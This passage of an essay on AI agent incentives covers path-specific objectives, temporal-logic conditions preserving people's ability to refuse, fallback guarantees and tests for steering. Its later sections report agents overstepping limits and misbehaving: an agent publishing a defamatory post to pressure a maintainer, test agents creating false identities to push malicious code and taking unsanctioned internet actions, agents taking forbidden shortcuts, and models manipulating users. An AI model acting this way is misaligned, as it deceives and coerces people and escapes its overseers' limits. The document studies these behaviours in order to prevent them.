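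*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this into a general method. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs are one example, because it might be unethical to rank them. Hospital staff's wariness of a robot is a milder case. Some wariness is useful, but few designers would want to write a reward for the right amount.

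A path-specific objective scores an action by its effects along chosen paths in the diagram, and leaves out its effect on the delicate variable. For the corridor robot, the steps are:

1. Choose a reference policy, here waiting.
2. Estimate how the delicate variable would behave under it. Here, P(A) is 0.80.
3. Score every policy using that estimate, but with the policy's own figures for everything else.

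In symbols, where π is the policy and π₀ is waiting:

score(π) = P(A | π₀) × P(G | A, π) + P(not A | π₀) × P(G | not A, π)

| Policy | P(G) with people's real reactions | P(G) with P(A) held at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0.912 | 0.912 |
| Informing | 0.951 | 0.912 |
| Pressuring | 0.980 | 0.892 |
| Provoking | 0.145 | 0.812 |

Pressuring people now scores less than waiting, because the robot is still penalized for driving fast but no longer rewarded for frightening people. The reward for making the assumption A false also disappears. If the hospital rewards A → G and holds P(A) at 0.80, every policy scores 0.992.

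The robot is neither penalized nor rewarded for informing people, so if it were penalized for any battery power the light used, it would leave the light off. A hospital that wants the light on has to require it separately.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but somebody is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so and collects the 10 points. The path-specific objective treats the short route as blocked even after the agent pushes the person out of the way, so the agent takes the long route and earns 1 point.

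They then made the agent act at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way, since the path was already clear. They consider this desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to an outcome it did not aim for. In a hospital, though, a robot could benefit from a lane that another robot cleared with its horn, so the designers need to apply the objective to every robot that uses the corridor.

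### Steering that nobody rewards

Removing the reward for steering people doesn't stop an agent from steering them as a side effect. Suppose the robot drives fast only to make up for lost time, and this frightens staff out of the lane. Their fear neither raises nor lowers its score. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under its definition of intention, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the diagram has a path from the decision through that outcome to the reward. The fast robot therefore doesn't intend to frighten the staff, though they are as frightened as they would be if it did.

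Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare something stable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people withstand influences from many directions, but they have no way to prove stability in general.

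Their experiment tested what happens without it, using a simulation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike in which users grow more interested in whatever topics a recommender shows them. They treated users' tastes as delicate, but left the recommender free to build loyalty by serving people well. They tried three estimates of how tastes would have developed: no change, the change under random recommendations, and a simple rule in which each user's favourite topic gains slightly. All three slowed the drift in tastes without meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time.

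Tastes still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them a little, and accurate ones changed them more, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics. The experiment also tested a remedy from the original simulation, which moves recommenders between groups of users so that they benefit less from changes they have caused. This reduced drift at first, while the recommenders were learning slowly, but later it made them more accurate, and drift increased. The same could happen in a hospital that rotated its robots between wards.

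To find side effects like these, designers need to look beyond control incentives. In a 2025 revision of their paper, Carey and colleagues added "impact incentives", which concern the variables an agent will affect, intentionally or not. A diagram can show designers that the fast robot will affect staff, but they still have to decide whether to allow this effect or restrict it, for instance by limiting the robot's speed near people.

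### When the diagram is wrong

The method protects people only from the kinds of influence that the designers have modelled. Holding P(A) fixed removes the reward for keeping people out of the lane, but the horn may also hurry those who do step in. Suppose this raises the pressuring robot's P(G given not A) from 0.5 to 0.7. Its score becomes 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.7 = 0.932, which is again higher than the score for waiting. Carey and colleagues warn that removing an incentive on one variable does little in practice if another variable can act as its proxy. The designers would also have to hold fixed how quickly people leave the lane.

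A diagram can also omit the person. Kasirzadeh and Evans begin with the usual model of a recommender, in which the state of the world is a record of recent clicks. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. The system's records for them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a node for the user's hidden interests. Without that node, the diagram shows no path from recommendations through the user to the reward. A log of the corridor robot's speed, position and deliveries similarly leaves out fear.

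They also find that remedies for reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, don't prevent user tampering. A recommender that polarises its users can leave that process intact, because it earns real clicks from the people it has changed.

Newer tools help designers draw causal diagrams, but they don't solve this problem. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm that automatically adds the reward nodes to a causal graph, but the designers must supply the graph. If they leave out an arrow from the robot's speed to people's fear, the algorithm won't add it. The designers also can't rely on logs alone to identify the robot's incentives. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model.

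Even with the right arrows, the numbers may be hard to estimate. The pressuring robot's 0.5 comes from the 2 runs in 100 in which somebody steps in despite the horn. The score should also cover the 18 runs in which the horn kept away somebody who would otherwise have stepped in. Nobody knows how often the fast robot would have delivered on time if those people had stepped in anyway. Its score could therefore be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.98, and the hospital couldn't be sure that waiting scored higher. Staged runs, in which volunteers step out on instruction, would narrow the range if the volunteers behaved like real staff.

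Longer sequences of decisions are harder still. The robot's current speed affects both where it will be in a second and what a pedestrian does next. Calculating the score requires combining the robot's real position with how the pedestrian would have reacted if the robot had waited, and no experiment can show both at once. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a simulation can calculate this combination, but doing so in real settings requires further assumptions.

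Designers also have to check that the new objective has changed the agent's behaviour. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls diagram analysis descriptive and argues for measuring whether an incentive alters what an agent does. An incentive that never enters the agent's decision problem has no effect. For example, if the corridor robot learned to use its horn under the old reward, it will keep using the horn until the hospital retrains it.

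### Predicting people who do react

A path-specific score misrepresents people's behaviour by design. This is harmless while the robot uses the score only to compare policies, but dangerous if it also uses it to predict what people will do. The score for provoking is 0.812, although the robot would deliver on only about one run in seven. Parking beside the doorway therefore appears to lower the chance of delivery by 0.10 compared with waiting, when it actually lowers it by 0.77. If the robot could save enough battery power by stopping there, it might do so and bring a crowd into its path.

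The robot can still see anyone who has already stepped out, as the ice-cream agent could see that the person was in the river. But it fails to account for reactions that haven't happened yet. A child might bolt into the lane when the robot accelerates, and a robot that planned as if its speed had no effect on people wouldn't slow down beforehand.

The designers can have the robot use a full response model to check whether a movement could hit someone, and hold P(A) at 0.80 only when it scores deliveries. On its own, this brings back the reward for using the horn. If the horn clears the lane, the safety check lets the robot drive faster, and more of its deliveries arrive on time. A movement should therefore pass only if it would be safe both when people react as the robot expects and when they behave as they would around a robot that waited. This double check is a proposal that nobody appears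 to have tested.

### When changing beliefs is the job

The corridor robot can earn its reward by driving well, whatever people think of it, but the shop rewards its refund agent only for the customer's decision. Suppose 60 customers in 100 accept the $20 when there is no deadline, and 85 accept it when the agent invents one. If the shop calculates the reward as if 60 in 100 accept either way, the agent earns nothing extra by lying, but it also earns nothing extra by explaining the offer clearly.

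Holding beliefs fixed also treats true and false ones alike. If a customer learns that she can return the headphones, the shop should welcome the change in her beliefs. The shop could instead use a truthful and complete offer as its reference policy. It would require the agent to make that offer, hold customers' choices at what they would be after hearing it, and reward the agent for quickly and accurately carrying out whatever the customer chose.

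Beliefs also matter when people supply the reward, for example by rating the agent. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which each action earns an immediate reward and an overseer's approval, and the agent ignores everything that comes later. It proves that such an agent has no control incentive on later states, meaning no incentive to influence them, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every later state. A corridor robot trained this way would gain nothing from frightening staff this month to get a clearer lane next month.

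But under the same theorem, the agent still has an incentive to control the current state and the approval itself. The robot still benefits from sounding its horn if that clears the lane within a single step, and from doing anything that makes the overseer think better of that step. The overseer should therefore judge from records the robot can't influence. The hospital could also take ratings from people who have worked with one robot and use them only to train a different one. The first robot would then gain nothing by winning those people over, although the second would still learn from opinions the first had shaped.

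## Keeping people able to refuse, and the guarantee standing if they do

A path-specific objective covers only the kinds of influence its designers thought of. Two further rules depend less on their foresight. The first requires that people can always break the assumption with little effort or loss, and the second requires the robot to achieve something useful even when they do.

### From assumption compatibility to its mirror image

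Synthesis researchers already protect the environment's ability to satisfy A. In *Synthesizing nonanomalous event-based controllers for liveness goals*, D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues (2013) propose a guideline called assumption compatibility, which requires that the environment be able to satisfy A whatever the system does. A synthesis program checks this by swapping the roles of the system and the environment, then looking for a strategy with which the environment can guarantee A. *Discrete Event Controller Synthesis*, part of the documentation for the synthesis tool MTSA, gives a one-line command for this check. Chatterjee and colleagues had earlier ruled out assumptions such as "the system's output eventually switches on", because the environment has no way to satisfy them.

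*Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2010) describes a factory where a robot arm carries products between an oven, a drill and a press. The arm must keep finishing products of both types, on the assumption that every product keeps turning up on the in tray. In the model, a product can turn up again only after the arm has put it on the out tray. An arm that left one product in the oven forever would make the assumption false, and would no longer have to finish any others. The check would therefore reject this assumption, but it would accept the weaker assumption that every finished product comes back.

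Bloem and colleagues call compatibility "rather strong". For example, in the maze with two robots, the assumption fails the check because the first robot could occupy one of the second robot's corners forever, even though it could instead wait its turn. The waiting strategy meets the condition that Majumdar and colleagues use, because that condition applies only to the strategy the system has chosen.

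The corridor assumption passes the compatibility check easily, since people can always stay out of the lane. The refund assumption passes too, since the customer can always type yes. Compatibility therefore does nothing about the horn or the false deadline, which get people to do the very thing that it keeps possible. A second condition, derived here from the published one, supplies what is missing:

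Compatibility: whatever the agent does, people can make A true.

Mirror condition: at every state a run can reach, people can still make A false, whatever the agent does next.

The mirror condition has to hold at every reachable state because a robot could behave well at first and then lock the doors. Designers can use a game to find out whether an agent can force A. If the two sides take turns and both see everything, one of them can always force a win. In that case, the mirror condition fails exactly when the agent can reach a state from which it can force A.

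This conflicts with the ranking by Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, in which the best system enforces both A and G. The mirror condition excludes the three of the 15 levels in which the system enforces A, including the best one, so the IT company would no longer move up the ranking by towing away every car on the road. In the highest remaining level, the system achieves G by itself and the environment can always still satisfy A.

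### Writing the condition as a formula

Ordinary temporal logic describes what happens during a run, but the mirror condition is about what somebody could do. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced a logic for such abilities, in which ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ φ means that the players in group C have a strategy that makes φ true whatever everyone else does.

One of their examples is a processor that must never lose access to a memory cell. An older logic could express only that the processor can always reach the cell if all the processors cooperate ("collaborative possibility"). The new operator can express that the processor will reach the cell no matter what the others do ("adversarial possibility"). A nurse who can leave the ward only if the robot unlocks the door has collaborative possibility but not adversarial possibility.

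For the corridor, the condition might read:

Always, for every person n beside the lane or at a door onto it: ⟨⟨n⟩⟩ (n is in the lane within 5 seconds)

The formula treats each person separately, because a version for everyone as a group would be true if one visitor could step out while the nurses were locked in. It needs a time limit because, without one, it would still hold for a nurse behind a door that locks for two minutes, who can step out eventually. It also refers to being in the lane, whereas A refers to stepping in front of a *moving* robot. If the formula used A's wording, a robot that stops when somebody approaches would fail it, because nobody could be sure of stepping out in front of that robot while it moves.

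The phrase "whatever everyone else does" covers everything the robot's software permits, so designers can meet the condition by taking options away from the robot, such as access to the door controls. They also have to exempt doors that the hospital locks for its own reasons. The time to check a formula like this grows only in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the formula, although a model with many variables can be enormous.

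A robot that locks the ward doors fails the condition. So does one that parks against a door that opens outwards, which the modifies clause couldn't prevent. But the horn passes, because a nurse who hears it can still walk into the lane. The false deadline also passes, because the customer can simply not type yes. (Once she has typed it, she can't take it back, so for refunds the condition can apply only until she confirms, unless the shop lets her withdraw.)

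No log can prove that a robot meets the condition. Majumdar and colleagues show this for a related condition of their own. They take a system that meets it and remove all but one of its possible runs. The reduced system no longer meets the condition, even though the original could have behaved the same way. In the corridor, the log of a month in which nobody stepped out would look the same whether the doors were open or locked. The hospital has to examine the robot's software and permissions, or have someone try the door.

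### Limiting what refusal costs

Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2022), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, model an election with a coercer. Each voter chooses one of two candidates and then decides whether to show the coercer her vote. The coercer then punishes her or doesn't. Their model makes it easy to compare two statements:

⟨⟨voter⟩⟩ (she votes for candidate 2)

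⟨⟨voter⟩⟩ (she votes for candidate 2 and is never punished)

The first is true, but the second is false because the coercer can punish her no matter what she shows him. A rule that required only the first would count this election as free.

Similarly, the corridor rule has to limit what it costs a nurse to step out. *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources*, a technical report from 2015, extends the logic to ask whether a group has a strategy that it can carry out within a budget. The goal and the budget have to apply to the same strategy. A nurse may be able to cross the corridor, and also be able to avoid any delay by staying where she is, without being able to cross promptly. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) makes this point for long-run average costs, where checking the two requirements separately is not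 enough in general. With a budget, the corridor condition becomes:

Always, for every person n beside the lane or at a door onto it: ⟨⟨n⟩⟩ (n crosses the lane, at an added cost of at most 2 seconds)

The added time is how much longer a person takes to cross than they would in front of a waiting robot, so the rule doesn't penalize the agent for the ordinary inconvenience of a busy corridor. Suppose a nurse crosses in 3 seconds when the robot waits. The pressuring robot speeds up and brakes late, so a careful nurse steps back to let it pass and takes 12 seconds to cross. The robot fails because it added 9 seconds. The robot with the floor light brakes as gently as the waiting one and adds no time.

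A bolder nurse might walk out anyway and still cross in 3 seconds if the robot managed to stop, so the test has to count the risk of a collision as well as her crossing time. If a crash counts as 100 seconds, as in Soni and Fox's controller, a 5% risk adds 5 seconds and the robot fails again. If a crash counts as only 3 seconds, as their pedestrians' behaviour implied, the same risk adds 0.15 seconds and the robot passes. Designers should base this figure on how badly a collision would hurt someone rather than on how boldly people walk.

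The budget doesn't catch deception. The customer with the scratched headphones believes she would lose $20 by declining, but she would lose nothing, because the offer was never going to expire. The shop could limit the believed cost instead, but that would also prevent the agent from mentioning a real deadline. A better measure is the gap between what she believes refusal would cost and what it would actually cost, which is $20 if the agent lies about the deadline and zero if it tells the truth. To measure it, the shop would have to ask customers what they had understood.

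Mikulski and colleagues restrict each player to strategies based on what that player can observe, but this doesn't let the logic detect the lie. The customer can refuse without any information, since "never type yes" works whatever the facts are. She has lost the ability to accept exactly when she would prefer the $20 to her real alternatives. The shop could require that ability instead, and the headphones conversation would then fail that requirement because the agent hid the option of a full refund.

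Such conditions are hard to check. With limited information, the problem is undecidable in general. Even in the simpler version that Mikulski and colleagues used, checking their whole voting model exceeded a two-hour limit with five voters. When they replaced most of the model with an assumption about the coercer, they could check it with six.

### A guarantee that weakens instead of lapsing

If people are able to refuse, some of them will. The assumption A is then false, and the robot satisfies A → G whatever it does. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes repairing the robot's behaviour when an assumption fails. For example, if a cup that a robot is carrying unexpectedly becomes empty, a language model suggests new skills, and a formal check accepts or rejects them.

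Designers can also prepare for failures in advance. In the air traffic example from Bloem and colleagues, the system needn't stop serving every plane when the 101st appears. It could turn away only the extra one or answer all of them a little late, and if it can in fact handle 101 planes, its service shouldn't suffer at all. Several methods of synthesis aim at this kind of behaviour:

| Method | What the system promises if A fails | Illustration |
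|---|---|---|
| Error-resilient synthesis | All of G, for as many violations of A as possible | A system that can handle 110 planes serves all 101 |
| k-resilient synthesis | All of G, if at most k violations occur between recovery periods | The system copes with two overloads if an hour of normal traffic follows |
| Robust synthesis | Only limited breaches of G after limited violations of A | Some planes wait during an overload, and then normal service resumes |

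*DCSYNTH* (2017) defines a recovery period as at least b consecutive time steps in which the assumption holds, so designers have to choose both b and k. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) instead computes the highest resilience a controller can achieve, without trying one k after another. It also finds that the most resilient controller may not behave best in other respects.

*Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) defines robustness precisely: a finite number of violations of A can cause only a finite number of breaches of G. Since any violation could be the last, the system has to keep returning to normal service. This is useful for a circuit that runs indefinitely, but it guarantees a hospital very little, because a robot makes only a finite number of deliveries in its lifetime and all of them could be late without breaking the guarantee.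 The hospital needs a fallback guarantee with a numerical limit.

Another approach weakens an assumption after it has been violated. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) start from a recorded violation and rewrite A to allow it, while weakening G as little as possible. Their example is an arbiter, a component that decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection. Its designers assumed that nobody would ever lock it. When somebody did, an earlier repair method dropped the assumption, along with the guarantee that a locked arbiter grants no access. Georgescu and colleagues point out that assuming every lock eventually ends would preserve all the guarantees. They also warn of the trivial solution of replacing A and G with statements that are always true.

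The method depends on someone observing violations of the assumption, but an agent that successfully steers people prevents them. A hospital whose robot keeps everyone out of the lane would never discover that a weaker assumption would have been enough.

### Ten minutes instead of five

Suppose the hospital adds a fallback to the corridor specification. If somebody steps into the lane, a delivery within ten minutes counts as a success, and the robot achieves this 95% of the time under every policy. The score for waiting is then 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.982.

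| Policy | Five minutes only | With the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0.912 | 0.982 |
| Informing | 0.951 | 0.986 |
| Pressuring | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Provoking | 0.145 | 0.952 |

Pressuring still scores highest, but its advantage over waiting has fallen from 0.068 to 0.007, because each percentage point added to P(A) now raises the score by 0.04 of a point instead of 0.39. Informing now beats pressuring if the hospital penalizes the disturbance to people by counting each noisy run as even 0.4% of a failed delivery. Previously, the penalty had to be about 3%. A learning agent would also have more trouble finding pressuring's advantage. A significance test would need about 4,300 runs under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting it, up from about 170.

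These figures assume that the hospital values a ten-minute delivery as much as a five-minute one. Suppose instead that a late delivery is worth half as much, and that the waiting robot makes 60% of its disrupted deliveries on time and 35% late, while the pressuring robot makes 50% of its own on time and 45% late. Pressuring then gains 0.038, more than half the original advantage. The fallback removes the incentive to pressure people only to the extent that a late delivery is acceptable. For urgent medicines it may not be, in which case the hospital would do better to send a porter.

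The fallback also reduces how much a robot loses by making the assumption false. Provoking people used to ruin most deliveries, but now it is only 0.03 worse than waiting. A robot running late in an empty corridor would gain by luring somebody into the lane, because it would then have ten minutes instead of five. The hospital can prevent this by giving the same credit for a late delivery whether or not anybody stepped into the lane.

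The shop can use a fallback too. At the earlier acceptance rates, 60% without a deadline and 85% with a false one, lying raises the agent's average reward by 0.25 per conversation if the shop rewards only acceptances. If the shop also gives 0.95 of the reward when a customer declines and the agent leaves the offer open, the agent averages 0.980 when it is honest and 0.9925 when it lies. The gain from lying falls to about 0.013, even though the rule doesn't mention deadlines or lies.

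### The price of depending on people less

The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes designers who model people as adversaries, as collaborators or as agents whose behaviour is uncertain. In *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance*, Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues (2025) identify problems with the first two approaches. Treating people as adversaries is overcautious, and often no strategy can succeed against everything a person might do. Treating them as collaborators allows a reliable joint strategy, but the person has to act as the strategy prescribes.

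In the main example, a robot arm and a person take turns placing and removing blocks on a grid of nine cells. The robot has to keep returning to arrangements with at least four blocks and no two next to each other. The person has a different pattern in mind, which the robot isn't told, and could keep undoing the robot's work forever. The robot therefore tries adapting to the person first. If the person seems to be filling a diagonal, the robot aims for an arrangement that includes the diagonal. It asks for a particular move, on a display, only when the person blocks its progress more often than a set threshold.

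They measured the effect of that threshold in a simulated kitchen where a robot and a simulated human make soup. When the two had the same recipe, the robot never needed to ask for anything. When the recipes differed but one soup could satisfy both, the robot's recipe was satisfied in up to 95% of runs if it asked often, and in just over 70% if it asked rarely. The robot therefore succeeded up to a quarter less often when it left people alone. Its guarantee still assumes that the human eventually does as the robot asks, so an agent rewarded for making soup would gain from making its requests harder to ignore.

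The guarantee always depends partly on people. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that if a robot's action can either succeed or fail, a worst-case environment can make it fail every time, so no controller can guarantee that it will finish the task. Designers have to assume that the action eventually works. In the corridor, somebody could stand in the lane all day, which would make even the ten-minute fallback impossible. The last fallback should be something the robot can do alone, such as stopping and calling a porter. Bloem and colleagues describe a method for controllers that must warn a human operator before handing over and avoid calling the operator unnecessarily.

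A robot that relies less on people is also slower. In the comparison with SLIDE, the robot that planned for the worst case held its arm back until the person had moved away. The ability condition adds to this problem, because people who learn that they can always step out without penalty may do so more often, and the robot may stall. If a hospital finds this unacceptable, it can agree crossing times with its staff, which is better than letting the robot learn what frightens them.

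### Which rules to combine

The table compares the five rules a specifier could adopt. A good rule would stop the first three kinds of influence and still allow informing.

| Rule | Restricting | Pressuring | Manipulating | Informing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default-behaviour bound | Forbids it beyond the tolerance | Forbids it beyond the tolerance | Forbids it beyond the tolerance | Forbids it too, unless the designers widen the range |
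| Modifies clause | Forbids locking doors, but not blocking them | Forbids the horn, but not speeding up | Forbids lies, if messages must be accurate | Allows it |
| Path-specific objective | Removes the reward, if modelled | Removes the reward, if modelled | Removes the reward, if modelled | Removes the reward |
| Ability with a cost bound | Forbids it | Forbids it, if the costs are realistic | Misses it | Allows it |
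| Fallback guarantee | Reduces the reward | Reduces the reward | Reduces the reward | Allows it, for little reward |

Together, the ability condition with a cost bound and the modifies clause with its accuracy requirement cover the most cases. The first rules out locked doors, blocked doors and aggressive driving, and the second rules out lies. Both allow the light on the floor. They still let an agent mislead people with true statements or charm them into agreeing.

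For those cases, it helps if the agent has little to gain. A path-specific objective can remove the reward completely, but only for influence the designers included in their diagram. A fallback guarantee leaves a small reward but needs no model of how people respond, so it also weakens the incentive to use methods nobody anticipated. For most designers, it is the better rule to add first. The default-behaviour bound is too blunt to use as a prohibition, but it works as an alarm. If P(A) changes a lot, the hospital can tell that something has affected people, even if no other rule caught it.

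## Testing an agent for steering

Designers who adopt such rules still need to test whether their agent steers people. Two events in 2026 suggest what to look for. In each, an agent could succeed only if a particular person agreed, and when that person refused, the agent responded with pressure or deceit.

### An attack on a volunteer

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. Its volunteer maintainers decide which changes to accept. In February 2026, one of them, Scott Shambaugh, closed a code contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires every new contribution to involve a human who understands the change. Mossdorf adds in *WTF* that the maintainers had set this task aside for people new to the project.

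The agent then published a post about Shambaugh on its own blog. In the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he says the agent looked up personal information about him, presented invented details as fact, and accused him of prejudice and insecurity. He took the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. That would be pressuring, since it worsens the consequences of refusing for him and for any other maintainer who reads the post. It didn't work, and the agent published an apology a day later.

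The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh quotes the operator at length in a later AI Incident Database post. The operator had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and usually answered its questions about comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

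The file that defined the agent's personality described it as a programming god and included the instruction "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when that line had appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. He had no record of the agent's activity beyond what it did in public. If he is right, the agent probably did the steering, but its operator had made such behaviour more likely by leaving it unsupervised with combative instructions.

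### False identities in a security test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was asking agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

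In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI says the attempts failed and that it found no resulting harm, but that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse, so these figures don't describe the models the public can use. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them to. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going out of scope. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

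In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell emphasised the role of the people who set up the test: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, was more worried that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators hadn't authorised. Mitchell's explanation fits the malicious code better than the false identities, because AISI had asked for an attack on a simulated network, but the agent decided for itself to deceive an uninvolved maintainer.

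Neither agent had a written assumption about people, so these events show the behaviour that specifiers should worry about, but not the exact failure, in which an agent satisfies A → G by making A true. If "the maintainer approves the change" had been a written assumption, both agents would have been trying to make it true.

### Agents take shortcuts when the permitted route is blocked

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) measured how often agents break rules because doing so is useful. They built seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is running out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can scale down the team's services or request an extension. The shortcut is to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The researchers ran ten models three times on each of eight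 versions of every task, for 1,680 runs in total. Software scored each run from the state of the files and tools, so an agent couldn't improve its score by describing its work favorably.

Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The rate depended heavily on how the task was set up.

| Change to the task | Change in the shortcut rate |
|---|---|
| Block the official route | +15.7 percentage points |
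| Permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| State the rule vaguely | +4.8 |
| Describe the task as critical | 0.0 |
| Permit the shortcut, but make it useless instead of useful | −7.6 |

Blocking the official route raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. In most of the cases reviewers confirmed, the agent had tried the official route first. When each was short 500 credits, GLM-5.1 took the credits from the other team and wrote that finance would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

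A follow-up tested remedies on the two Gemini models, which had produced two-thirds of the shortcuts. With the official route blocked on three of the tasks, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. The number fell to 4 when they could complete the task by reporting that they were blocked. A reminder of the policy and a more specific rule each had the same effect. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, though the 18 runs in each group came from only three tasks and two models.

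None of the tasks involved a live person, so the experiment measured rule-breaking rather than steering. But a person who refuses blocks the official route in much the same way, as Shambaugh did when he closed the contribution, so a test in which everyone cooperates would miss most of this behaviour.

### An agent can be honest in one task and manipulative in another

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments: a negotiation, a debate, a shared village fund, a sales conversation, a committee choosing between candidates, and an email inbox. In each environment, they varied the reward, the agent's instructions (from forbidding manipulation to permitting it), and the difficulty, meaning how much the agent needs manipulation to succeed. In the sales conversation, for example, a scripted buyer asks five factual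 questions, and software compares the answers with the product's records. The difficulty rises as the product changes from a good one to a defective one that an honest seller couldn't sell.

The researchers ranked the models by how much they manipulated in each of the first five environments, then compared the rankings. The average correlation between pairs of environments was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relationship. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in the sales conversation. Each correlation is imprecise because it is based on only six models, but none was above 0.55.

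Changing the difficulty had the largest effect in environments where an agent could gain by misrepresenting facts. Changing the instructions and rewards mattered more where it could gain by misrepresenting what it would do or by acting manipulatively. Zaman and colleagues worked out this division from five environments and correctly predicted the results of the sixth. The evidence is still thin, because a statistical test that allowed for the small number of environments didn't find a significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.106).

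The refund agent's one-minute deadline is a false statement of fact, so the shop should vary how attractive the honest offer is. The corridor robot's sudden acceleration is closer to a threat about what it will do, so the hospital should vary the robot's instructions and what it gains from a clear lane. A good result in one of these tests would be little evidence of a good result in the other.

The way testers apply an incentive matters too. In the negotiation, agents lost points for misstating how much they valued something. When the penalty was large enough to make lying a certain loss, five of the six models almost stopped lying. In other environments, prompts that only restated or emphasised a goal the agent already had made little difference. *Instrumental Choices* likewise found that calling the task critical changed nothing. Testers therefore can't create a realistic temptation just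 by writing "this sale is very important" in the prompt.

### Goals in the system prompt

A developer can also steer users by giving the agent a goal that concerns them. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this through the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which somebody asks for advice on, say, a purchase or a career, and tested 13 models on them. Another model, GPT-4o, played the user for four turns. A version of GPT-4o also scored the conversations for 15 manipulative tactics, each from 0 to 10.

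They then repeated the scenarios with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4, adding one of two sets of instructions. In the first set, they told the model to pursue a particular outcome, such as pushing the user towards one option, prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent. This raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score for encouraging dependency by 0.70 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36. In the second set, they told the model to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, which lowered the same scores by 1.41 and 1.03. With GPT-5.4, neither set made much difference to how well the simulated users resisted manipulation.

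These results are compatible with the weak effect of stated incentives in the six environments. Yue and colleagues gave the model a new goal, whereas the ineffective prompts mostly repeated one it already had. Even in their baseline, every scenario gave the assistant an objective that the user couldn't see. A shop that finds its agent manipulating customers should therefore first read its own prompt. If the shop instructed the agent to maximise accepted offers, it is responsible for at least part of the steering.

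### A test procedure

The following procedure combines features of these experiments with the policy-change test. Nobody appears to have published or tried the full procedure. The examples use the refund agent.

1. **Make success depend on a reluctant person.** The test customer should want to return the headphones, or be undecided. A customer who would take the $20 anyway gives the agent no reason to steer.
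2. **Vary how much success depends on that person.** In one version, the agent can close the case only if the customer accepts. In another, it can close the case whatever she decides. This has to be a real difference in the task, since a sentence in the prompt may have no effect. If false deadlines become rarer when the agent no longer needs a yes, the incentive is probably causing them. If they don't, the agent may have learned the habit in training and kept it.
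3. **Include an honest way to report failure.** The agent should be able to record that the customer declined, and the shop should accept this as a finished job. Testers should also run the test without this option, to see how the agent behaves when honesty leaves it stuck. They need to record the order of events as well. In one run of *Instrumental Choices*, the agent filed its report only after overriding a control and completing the task.
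4. **Compare the agent with the reference policy.** Here the reference is a truthful and complete offer, made to the same kinds of customer.
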